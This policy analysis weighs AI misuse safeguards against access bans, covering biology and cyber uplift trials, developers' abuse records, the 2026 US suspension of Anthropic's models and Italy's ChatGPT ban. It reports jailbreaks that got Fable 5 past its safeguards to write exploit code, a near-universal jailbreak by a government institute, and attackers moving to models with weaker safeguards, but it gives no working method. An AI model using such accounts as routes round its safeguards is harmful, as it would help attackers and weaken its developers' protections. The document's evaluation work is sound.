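An uplift trial is designed like a drug trial. Researchers randomly assign people to two groups, give one group an AI model and the other only the internet, and set both the same task. Because assignment is random, the groups should otherwise be alike. If 10% of the internet group and 15% of the AI group succeed, the AI group's success rate is 1.5 times the internet group's. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), evaluators treat the difference as evidence of what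 the model adds to real-world risk.

Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use a proxy task, such as a harmless laboratory procedure that takes similar skills, a set of difficult questions or a written plan. (The word "uplift" presumes that the model helps. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label because the evidence doesn't always support that.)

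### Novices in the laboratory and at the computer

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, explains that nobody knew whether a novice could use such answers to do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial to test this, which the non-profit Active Site ran from June to August 2025.

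In the trial, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Massachusetts. They attempted five tasks that together modelled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The 77 people in the AI group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody received a protocol or any technical instruction.

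Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for rates of 40.4% in the AI group and 18.8% in the internet group. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a survey of 77 forecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists before the trial, whose forecasts of 27% and 12% were also too high. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

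In the AI group, 68.8% grew cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in an analysis they added afterwards, and estimated that a model makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely (0.74 to 2.62). But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

The effect is much larger for work done entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems, some with time limits of up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (2.63 to 6.87), and outscored experts on three of the four sets that experts also attempted. The design was weaker than Active Site's because ten participants alternated between working with and without AI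 in a fixed order. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the novices were not using the models' full capabilities.

The gap between the two trials may be due to tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire only by doing the work, or to bad advice from the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the Active Site transcripts and notebooks for a task that begins with choosing the right pieces of DNA, which needs no manual skill. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials as choosing correctly. But many had requested several pieces, and the notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt. Four more used the wrong method. Twelve of the remaining 29 succeeded, or 41%, compared with 21% of the original 56.

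The 29 may have been more able than the rest, so 41% is probably too high for novices in general. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and give better answers to badly written questions, so that part of the barrier was temporary. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) also argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse takes only basic laboratory skills. The Active Site trial gives this claim some support, because more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which the organisers had expected to be hard.

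### Developers' trials and newer models

Developers' own trials are smaller. In 2025, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had a version of Claude without safeguards, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). The institute listed no such trial for six other developers. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, and the group with the less capable Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high, but it gives no confidence intervals. It also lists an Anthropic laboratory trial with eight people that found no evidence of uplift.

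Anthropic ran two further biology trials on Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of the results, reports that people writing a virology protocol made an average of 4.3 critical errors with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol. People made more errors with Opus 4.6 than with the older Opus 4.5, so a difference of one error may be noise. In the other trial, which asked for plans for a biological catastrophe, the graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model's help and likely to succeed.

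A null result from a small trial is weak reassurance. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices planned the reconstruction of a virus with either the company's Beam model or Kimi K3, an existing competitor. Reflection concludes that neither model offers material uplift, but the data can't support this conclusion. The company acknowledges that the sample was small, that one outlier affected the results and that the study was not statistically significant. Comparing a new model with one that people can already use still makes sense when a developer is deciding whether to release it, because the comparison measures how much the release would add to what an attacker can already do.

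The newest models in the Active Site trial date from August 2025. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic judges that its models from that year were well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but it no longer gives that assurance for its current models. In June 2026, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It based this judgement on its own tests, as nobody has run a trial with such actors.

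Outside assessments also show that models have improved but still have gaps. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites work in which frontier models could accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA, but describes the evidence that models help people do laboratory work as mixed. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute found models had become better at biology questions but still struggled to design a plasmid (a ring of DNA used to carry genes) from start to finish.

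### How much a safeguard could remove

None of these trials compared the same model with and without its safeguards. Active Site switched the classifiers off, and Anthropic removed the safeguards for its acquisition trial. Zhang and colleagues left safeguards on, and 89.6% of their participants reported little difficulty in getting the information they wanted. Adding a third group that used a model with its safeguards on would directly measure how much safeguards reduce the uplift.

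Without that group, the trials give only an upper limit. A perfect safeguard leaves attackers with the internet, so if a model multiplies the number of successful attacks by $r$, the safeguard removes at most

$$1 - \frac{1}{r}$$

of them. The next table applies this to the trial results.

| Ratio | Source of the ratio | Most that a perfect safeguard could remove |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | Hong and colleagues, lower end | nothing |
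| 1.42 | Hong and colleagues, central estimate | 30% |
| 2.62 | Hong and colleagues, upper end | 62% |
| 4.16 | Zhang and colleagues, central estimate | 76% |

The limit for a perfect ban is the same. Both limits assume that a ratio measured on a proxy task applies to real attacks, which is doubtful. Active Site's trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and its participants never had to join the tasks into one project. The ratio for a whole attack could be lower than for one task if models help little with the omitted stages, or higher if small effects at every stage multiply. Trials also fix the number of people who try, whereas a capable model might lead more people to think an attack is worth attempting.

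### Cyberattacks

There are fewer human trials on cyberattacks. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) is a case study of how an AI agent helped a novice get started in hacking competitions. Schachner concluded that the agent lowered the first barriers by providing an overview and structure. The study had no control group, so it can't show how much further the novice got than someone without AI would have.

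Trials with people matter less for cyberattacks than for biology, because a model can carry out much of a cyberattack itself, so testing the model alone comes closer to measuring what its user could do. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 was far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at tasks such as writing exploits, and by September 2026 Anthropic rated Mythos 5.1 as equal to or better than Mythos 5. The tests don't include a victim who notices the attack, or a defender who has already used a similar model to fix the flaw.

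### What developers' records count

Anthropic's published cases have become more serious. In March 2025, Anthropic described someone who used Claude to process stolen passwords for security cameras, but could not confirm that the person had used them successfully. Its September 2026 report, which covers December 2025 to August 2026, documents thefts. Suspected members of the criminal group ShinyHunters took more than a terabyte of data from one technology company, including millions of payment card records. Another member broke into a software provider and took data from about 200 of its customers. A Russian espionage operation copied over 300,000 identity records from a North African government agency. In two weeks of April 2026, a network of dating apps used 4,700 AI personas to talk to at least 25,000 people, who thought they were talking to humans.

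These cases show that criminals and spies use AI in operations that do real damage, but not how much of the damage AI caused. ShinyHunters was stealing data before it used AI, and there is no similar group without AI to compare it with. Anthropic tries to assess uplift by how far AI increased an attack's speed, scale and depth, but these are investigators' judgements about what would have happened without AI. It also warns that these are its most notable cases and "aren't typical misuse".

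The way cases are selected can also distort trends in larger counts. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Anthropic chose accounts whose activity it could describe in enough detail, so the rise could partly reflect better investigation or a change in which cases left detailed evidence.

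The number of banned accounts is the largest figure in these records but the least informative about harm. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) reports banning 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months, according to an earlier edition (Anthropic, 2026). The almost eightfold rise could reflect more misuse, but also more users, better detection or more fake accounts. The totals include every kind of violation, such as using Claude from an unsupported country, and one user can hold thousands of accounts. Anthropic accused Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, of using 5,380 fraudulent accounts to pass its own customers' requests to Claude.

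Appeals give some indication of how often people are banned wrongly. Users appealed 398,000 times in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, about one for every nine or ten appeals. The reversals were only 0.4% of all bans, but some wrongly banned people presumably never appealed.

Records sometimes show that a safeguard changed what people did. One researcher planned experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals with help from Claude, and classifiers confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic estimates that the help was mostly clerical. Employees of Zhipu, another Chinese developer, tried to copy the cyber abilities of Claude Fable, gave up, and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and a competitor's model because they considered those models' safeguards weaker. A platform serving virologists used other models for requests that Claude would refuse, and its operator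 regained access to Claude within days of being banned. In all three cases the safeguard worked on the model it protected, but the harm it prevented depends on how much less useful the substitute model was.

Apart from one case of copying, none of the misuse in the September report involved Fable or Mythos models. Their stricter safeguards may explain this, but Fable was on sale for less than three of the nine months covered, and attackers may have found cheaper models good enough. Bengio and colleagues also say that evidence on how well safeguards work in the real world is limited.

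### Frequent harms and rare ones

COVID-19 case counts had some of the same faults as ban counts, since they depended on how many people got tested. Irons and Raftery also had daily deaths from 50 states with different policies, but they still could not estimate the effect of school closure with any precision.

Fraud and intrusion are common enough for a comparable study. A developer could test an identity check by introducing it for a random half of new accounts. If the check reduced the share of accounts used for fraud within a month from 1% to 0.8%, the developer would need about 35,000 accounts in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A company that bans millions of accounts in six months has enough accounts for this. It could introduce the check in stages, as it might do anyway for technical reasons, so that no one would be left unprotected for long.

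The outcome is hard to measure because a developer sees requests, while the losses appear in the records of banks, insurers and the police. Comparing accounts would also miss people who moved to another company's model. A better study would introduce the check in some countries before others and compare total fraud losses, including fraud committed without AI. Like the comparison of states during the pandemic, it would have trouble isolating the check's effect if governments and banks took other measures at the same time.

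No such study is possible for an attack that kills thousands of people. If attacks happen independently at an average rate of $\lambda$ per year, the chance of seeing none in $t$ years is

$$P(\text{none}) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

Suppose that AI without safeguards would cause one such attack every 50 years, and that safeguards halve the rate. The probability of three years without an attack would be 94% without safeguards and 97% with them, so three such years would be very weak evidence that the safeguards work. It would take about 300 years without an attack to favour that conclusion by 20 to 1, and the models and safeguards would have changed many times by then.

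Counting early warning signs instead of attacks helps only a little, because analysts can't infer from the number of suspicious projects or blocked requests how many would have ended in an attack. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It published five biology cases it considered worrying, but doesn't assert that any of the scientists intended harm. Two of the five, on venoms and toxins, went ahead largely unblocked because the classifier covered known weapons rather than new compounds.

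Analysts therefore have to model the harm from such attacks, as Anterola and colleagues do. Uplift trials can help them estimate the chance that an attempt succeeds, but the number of attempts is mostly guesswork, so they could credit a safeguard or a ban with preventing a catastrophe that nobody was going to attempt.

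## What happened when access to AI was cut off

Governments have at least twice cut off a widely used AI model and later allowed it back. Italy blocked ChatGPT for four weeks in April 2023, and a US order took two Anthropic models offline for 19 days in June 2026. In both cases the same people had a model, lost it and got it back, so researchers could estimate how much the loss harmed them. No published study measures how much misuse either ban prevented.

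### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. At 5:21 pm that Friday, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop giving foreign nationals access. The order covered foreigners living in the US and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* cites a Bloomberg report on the department's letter. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

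The department did not publish the order, and Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports the general reason given by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wrote that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models.

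The more specific reason was that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive phoned the Treasury Secretary about the jailbreak. It also cites David Sacks, a White House adviser, who said the White House had first asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix or withdraw Fable 5, and that Amodei had declined.

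A team at the UK's AI Security Institute had separately announced "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak. Within a few hours the team got harmful answers to single questions, and after two more days it could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a harmful task. It is unclear whether this influenced the order.

Anthropic objected that the flaws in the Amazon report were minor and that other public models could find them without any jailbreak. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it later tested eight less capable models on the one exploit, and all eight produced the same demonstration. They included its own Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. The company also argued that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so a rule of recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases.

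If the tests are right, the technique in the Amazon report gave attackers no uplift, so blocking it with a safeguard or a ban could not reduce harm. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. The objection also doesn't address the larger worry that a narrow jailbreak might be an early sign of a wider one, since Fable 5 contains the abilities of Mythos 5 behind a set of safeguards. A government that doubted those safeguards had some reason to pause the release while it checked them, but it has published no assessment showing whether this was its reasoning.

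According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a company by private letter without their approval. Kessler would not confirm or deny the report about Amazon's chief executive, and said the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model.

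The legal basis was also new. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In three earlier opinions, the department had also said that using software remotely is not an export. One customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that some observers suspected the government of singling out Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon.

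Skipping the review let the government act three days after the release, and speed is valuable when a harm is hard to reverse. But it also meant that the department did not have to tell anyone outside it what the order would prevent or how much it would cost.

### What changed before the models returned

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 back for a list of approved organisations. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the list included over 100 US companies and federal agencies. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

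According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to new models and their safeguards. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls.

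The main technical change was the classifier that Anthropic added to stop the technique in the Amazon report. The company acknowledges that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gives no figure.

It is hard to see how those extra false positives improved security. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the eight models that could produce the same exploit, so an attacker using this technique loses almost nothing. The promises of earlier testing and faster reporting may be more useful, since they apply to more serious jailbreaks. If Sacks's account is right, the government had asked for a fix and been refused, so the order may have secured those promises. That would be a benefit of being able to withdraw a model, though a much shorter or narrower withdrawal might have achieved it too.

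### How a rule for foreigners became a ban on everyone

Americans lost access to the models, even though the order did not apply to them, because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. Companies that sell online services can usually estimate where a customer is, but a location check would misclassify both a French citizen in Boston and an American in Paris.

Governments had the same difficulty in early 2020. Only infected people needed to stay home, but with few tests available, officials could not tell who was infected, so they asked everyone to stay home. Testing and tracing made narrower rules possible. The equivalent for AI models is a system for verifying users, which has to exist before an emergency because it takes too long to build during one.

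The letter of 26 June solved the problem. It named organisations instead of nationalities and exempted their foreign employees, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes. Anthropic already knew which organisations used Mythos 5, so it could have complied with such a rule from the start. The ban was therefore so broad partly because of how it was drafted. There was no list of organisations for Fable 5, which Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

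Nationality is also a poor guide to who will misuse a model. Most foreign users are harmless, and an intelligence service that wants access can use an American's stolen account. The controls shut out people the government had no reason to fear. The British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies doing vital research had lost access overnight. Axios reported that the loss set back the cyber capabilities of US allies. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still negotiating to restore its foreign partners' access to Mythos 5.

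### What programmers lost in the suspension

Programmers provide the best measure of the loss, because their work leaves a public record. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can label each piece of work with the model that helped produce it. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) used these labels to find 297 developers who had worked with Fable 5 in its first three days and 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Hua then compared the share of each group's pull requests (proposed changes to a program) that projects accepted within seven days.

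The developers quickly switched to other models. Fable 5's share of their labelled pull requests fell from 82.3% to 0.9%, and three-quarters of the pull requests during the suspension named Opus 4.8. Access to Fable 5 raised the acceptance rate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% interval −1.4 to 4.3). The developers opened about as many pull requests per day during the suspension (5.0) as before the release (4.8) or after access returned (5.2), although Hua had no reliable comparison group for that count.

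The loss was too small to detect for ordinary programming. On a standard test of programming tasks, Fable 5 solved 80.0% and Opus 4.8 solved 69.2%. Hua suspects that developers mostly give AI tools work the older model can already do, in which case the difference on harder tasks wouldn't matter much to them.

The outcome measure is blunt, however. Before Fable 5 came out, projects accepted 92.7% of these developers' pull requests within a week, which left little room for improvement. In a sample of about 2,000 pull requests, the developers who wrote them had merged 95%, so acceptance mostly shows that the developer considered the work finished, not how long it took or how good it was. The developers had also used Fable 5 for only three days, too short to start projects that depended on it, so taking a model away after a year might do far more harm.

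After the suspension, Fable 5's share recovered only to 26.9%. Price and false positives may explain part of the change, because after 7 July subscribers could use Fable 5 only by spending usage credits, and the new classifier was interrupting more of their coding. The partial recovery is therefore uncertain evidence of how much people had missed the model.

Nobody has made a similar estimate for the people with most to lose, such as security teams using Mythos 5. The harm to Anthropic is also uncertain. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company's share prospectus lists lost revenue, disruption and reputational harm among the possible effects of government actions. Customers who lose access to a model overnight may avoid building on the next one, even after access returns.

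### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 because it believed that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train the model. The ban ended in late April after OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns. The ban is easier to study than the US suspension because it affected Italy but not its neighbours, though it had nothing to do with misuse.

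In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared over 8,000 users of the programming site GitHub in Italy, Austria and France. They reported that Italian output fell by about 50% in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered. The 50% figure refers to software releases by users who listed an employer or other organisation. Only about 2.4% of these users published a release on a typical day, and the ban lowered that share by 1.2 percentage points. Broader measures of the same users' activity showed no significant change.

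*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which replaced the first paper, did not confirm the 50% fall in programmers' output. It covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain, and compared the four working days before the ban with the four after it. Overall output did not change significantly, but Italian users became less likely to close an issue (resolve a reported problem). The chance of closing one on a given day fell by 0.45 percentage points from about 1.4%, or roughly a third.

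Less experienced users became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days, and projects accepted more of their work. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that the ChatGPT of 2023 gave beginners code with errors they could not easily spot, though they allow that it may just have distracted them. The effect shrank within days.

In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for four months and reached a different conclusion. They found that losing ChatGPT reduced programmers' productivity by 6.4% and their use of new programming languages by 8.4%. Beginners' productivity fell most, the opposite of Kreitmeir and Raschky's result.

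Both studies may be right about the periods they cover. In the first few days people can finish work already under way, and the lack of help may slow them only when they start something new. A longer comparison can detect this slowdown, but it also gives other differences between countries, such as public holidays, more time to affect the result. A loss of around 6% over four weeks is plausible. Neither study supports the idea that a ban halves programmers' output for long.

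Investors reacted more strongly. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that Italian companies more exposed to the technology underperformed less exposed ones by around 9% during the ban. Market values depend on how long investors expect a ban to last, so this figure does not measure the work lost during the four-week ban. The same researchers later found, in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, that Italian financial analysts issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies.

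Many Italians looked for a way round the ban, such as a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. On the first working day, Google searches about VPNs were 52 percentage points higher than Kreitmeir and Raschky estimate they would have been without the ban, and over the week they averaged 21 points higher. Use of the hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals users' locations, rose by about 9%. These figures don't measure how many people got back into ChatGPT.

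Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that many companies forbid VPNs and Tor on work devices. Employees who followed those rules therefore lost access to ChatGPT, while people willing to break them could regain it within minutes. A ban meant to prevent misuse thus restricts legitimate users more than misusers, because a fraudster has more reason than an accountant to evade it and no employer to forbid the tools for doing so.

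People could use a VPN to get around Italy's ban, which applied in only one country. That did not work for the US suspension, because Anthropic had switched the models off worldwide. A person cut off in June 2026 could only switch to another model, and most of Hua's developers did so within a day.

### Releasing a model to defenders first

A developer can limit a model to a few organisations instead of releasing it publicly or withdrawing it entirely. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic considered the model too good at finding software flaws to distribute widely, so it shared the model with a limited group of companies and institutions. The programme, Project Glasswing, let defenders look for flaws before attackers had a tool of the same quality.

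On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI offered its new GPT-5.6 models only to what *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* describes as around 20 government-approved organisations, which the company did not name. OpenAI objected that such a process "keeps the best tools" from users, companies and cyber defenders, and should not become the norm. It released the models publicly on 9 July, after the government approved the release, according to Quartz (2026).

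The request came two weeks after the order against Anthropic. Compliance was formally voluntary, but Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit a model's spread if they did not cooperate.

Thirteen days is long enough for government testers to examine a model and its safeguards, but far too short to repair the world's software. A delay for testing can end when the tests do, but a delay for repairs has to last until other people finish the repairs, and neither the developer nor the government controls how long that takes.

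A limited release is better suited to repairs than a suspension because defenders can keep working. The June order cut off the people using Mythos 5 to find flaws. For two weeks, the order stopped the work that would justify keeping such a model from the public.

It is doubtful that defenders have used the time well. In November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* reported a critical review of Anthropic's public ledger of AI-found flaws by the security company VulnCheck. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the maintainers of the affected software. About 4% of the total had been fixed about seven months after defenders first received Mythos Preview.

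The count probably makes progress look worse than it was. Some reports were recent, a maintainer may fix a flaw before anyone updates the ledger, and a few hundred repairs to the most dangerous flaws could matter more than thousands of minor ones. Still, slow bookkeeping is unlikely to explain such a large gap. AI has made finding flaws fast, but someone still has to check each report, write a repair that breaks nothing else and persuade users to install it. Much widely used software depends on a few volunteers to do this work.

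### How long a restriction keeps its effect

A restriction on one company's model works only until another model can do the same job. When the US government restricted both Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models in June, it removed access to the most obvious substitutes, but open-weight models remained available.

Open-weight models appear to take months to catch up with the best publicly available closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model in early December, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind. The research group Epoch AI estimated a longer lag for cybersecurity in October, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). Both estimates leave out models that developers withhold from the public, and the lag behind any withheld model that is better than the public ones would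 be longer.

On a pessimistic reading, a ban soon loses its effect. A year-long ban can prevent misuse only until an equally capable open-weight model appears, which is about a quarter of the year if that takes three months and a little over half if it takes six and a half. Legitimate users can also switch to the new model, so they lose less from the ban. But everyone is then using a model without monitoring or lasting safeguards, and continuing the ban may do more harm than good.

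*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restrictions in general push people from auditable services to ones that can't be audited. It cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. The survey fits with the Italian searches for VPNs and shows that people evade bans, but not that the evasion does more harm than the ban prevents.

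On the other reading, a few months are exactly what defenders need. A restriction doesn't have to last if it protects people until a remedy arrives, as a closure can when a vaccine is near. For software, the remedy is the repair, and the value of a delay depends on how quickly repairs happen. Suppose that maintainers fix a constant share of the remaining known flaws each month, so that half are gone after a time $h$. The share still open when a substitute arrives after $L$ months is

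$$2^{-L/h}$$

The table applies this to the two estimated lags. The last row assumes that the reports in Anthropic's ledger arrived evenly over seven months, in which case fixing half of them would take nearly five years.

| Time to fix half of the known flaws | Still open after 3 months | Still open after 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 13% | 1% |
| 3 months | 50% | 22% |
| 12 months | 84% | 69% |
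| 57 months (the ledger's pace) | 96% | 92% |

If maintainers can fix half the flaws in a month, withholding a model for six months gives them time to fix nearly all the flaws that defenders have found. At the pace recorded in the ledger, more than nine in ten would still be open to attackers after the same delay. Speeding up repairs would reduce that share more than extending the ban. With a lag of six and a half months, cutting the time to fix half the flaws from twelve months to three lowers the share still open from 69% to 22%. Doubling the lag instead would lower it only to 47%.

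If the lag Epoch AI reported applies to Mythos Preview, open-weight models of similar ability would have been due in October or November 2026, about when VulnCheck found that 217 flaws had been fixed. The limited release gave defenders a head start, but this evidence suggests they had spent most of it finding flaws rather than repairing them. A developer that withholds a model to allow time for repairs could also pay for them or have the model draft them, and could report the most serious flaws to maintainers first.

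The case for restricting access to gain time is weaker in biology than in software. A maintainer can fix a program in an afternoon and send the fix to millions of computers, but there is no similar update for the human immune system. A few months might be enough to tighten checks on who can order synthetic DNA, but not to develop vaccines against every pathogen that a capable model might help someone make. A restriction justified by that danger would have to last much longer, while substitute models would keep appearing at the same pace.

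## Putting AI misuse controls into the same calculation

Irons and Raftery compared pandemic policies by adding what the measures cost to what the remaining infections cost. An analyst could compare AI policies in the same way, by adding the cost of the controls to the harm from whatever misuse still happens:

$$C(u) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,c_{\text{safeguards}}(u) + c_{\text{access}}(u) + \sum_j n_j(u)\,h_j\right]$$

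Here $u$ is the set of controls. The first term covers running the safeguards and the legitimate requests they block, and the second covers what people lose when they cannot use the model at all. For each type of misuse $j$, $n_j$ is the number of successful attacks in a year and $h_j$ is the loss from each attack. The best policy has the lowest total.

### What analysts know about each term

| Term in the pandemic study | AI counterpart | State of the evidence |
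|---|---|---|
| Number of infections | Number of successful misuse events | Roughly estimable for fraud and intrusion, unknown for catastrophic attacks |
| Cost of an infection | Loss from one event | Roughly estimable for fraud and intrusion, unknown for catastrophic attacks |
| Cut in the reproduction number | Share of expected harm that a control removes | Unknown, although developers have measured the share of test attacks blocked |
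| Effects that multiply | Layers that fail independently | Roughly estimable for a few pairs of safeguards, unknown for safeguards combined with a restriction |
| Supply cost of masks and tests | Computing cost and false positives | Measured by some developers |
| Cost of closures | Lost benefits of access | Roughly estimable for programmers over a few weeks, unknown for most other users |
| Voluntary caution | Precautions by potential victims, such as faster software repairs | Unknown |

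The choice between safeguards and an access restriction depends on how much harm each would prevent and how much people would lose without the model. Developers have mostly measured the parts of the calculation that matter least to this choice.

For catastrophic attacks, analysts have to ask experts for estimates. Anterola and colleagues point out that, for biological weapons, these experts have to reason about attacks that have never occurred. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, considers estimates from subject experts, professional forecasters and even language models that simulate experts. Nobody has a record of real attacks to check any of these estimates against, and groups of human experts disagree.

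In the largest survey so far, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but fell back to 0.4% if governments also required frontier models to keep their weights closed, developers added protection against jailbreaks, and companies that sell synthetic DNA had to screen their customers and orders.

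On those medians, the package removes 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI adds, or about 89%. This is the closest thing to an estimate of how much catastrophic harm safeguards prevent, but it reflects expert opinion on three measures combined, one of which, DNA screening, is not a control on AI. The experts also underestimated how fast AI was improving. Most expected it to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

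Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates the risk that a lone attacker or very small group will start an epidemic with an engineered virus. He multiplies the number of people with the skill by the shares who would try, escape detection and succeed. If AI gave the laboratory skill to another 10% of people with science and engineering degrees, and also helped with planning, he estimates that the annual probability of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1%. His 90% range for the higher figure is 0.15% to 13%. Such an epidemic would kill about 2.5 million people.

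The laboratory trials described earlier inform such estimates only indirectly. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, forecasters associated a fivefold increase in laboratory success due to AI with only a doubling in the risk of a human-caused outbreak. If they are right, even a perfect ban on a model with that effect would remove only half of that risk.

### Attackers who choose and disasters that dominate

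Unlike a virus, which cannot choose the state with the weakest rules, an attacker can choose the developer with the weakest safeguards. Suppose three developers offer equally capable models. Two of them stop 99% of harmful requests and the third stops 50%. If attackers pick a developer at random, about 17% of their requests succeed. If they all choose the third developer, 50% succeed, and additional safeguards at the other two will not lower that figure.

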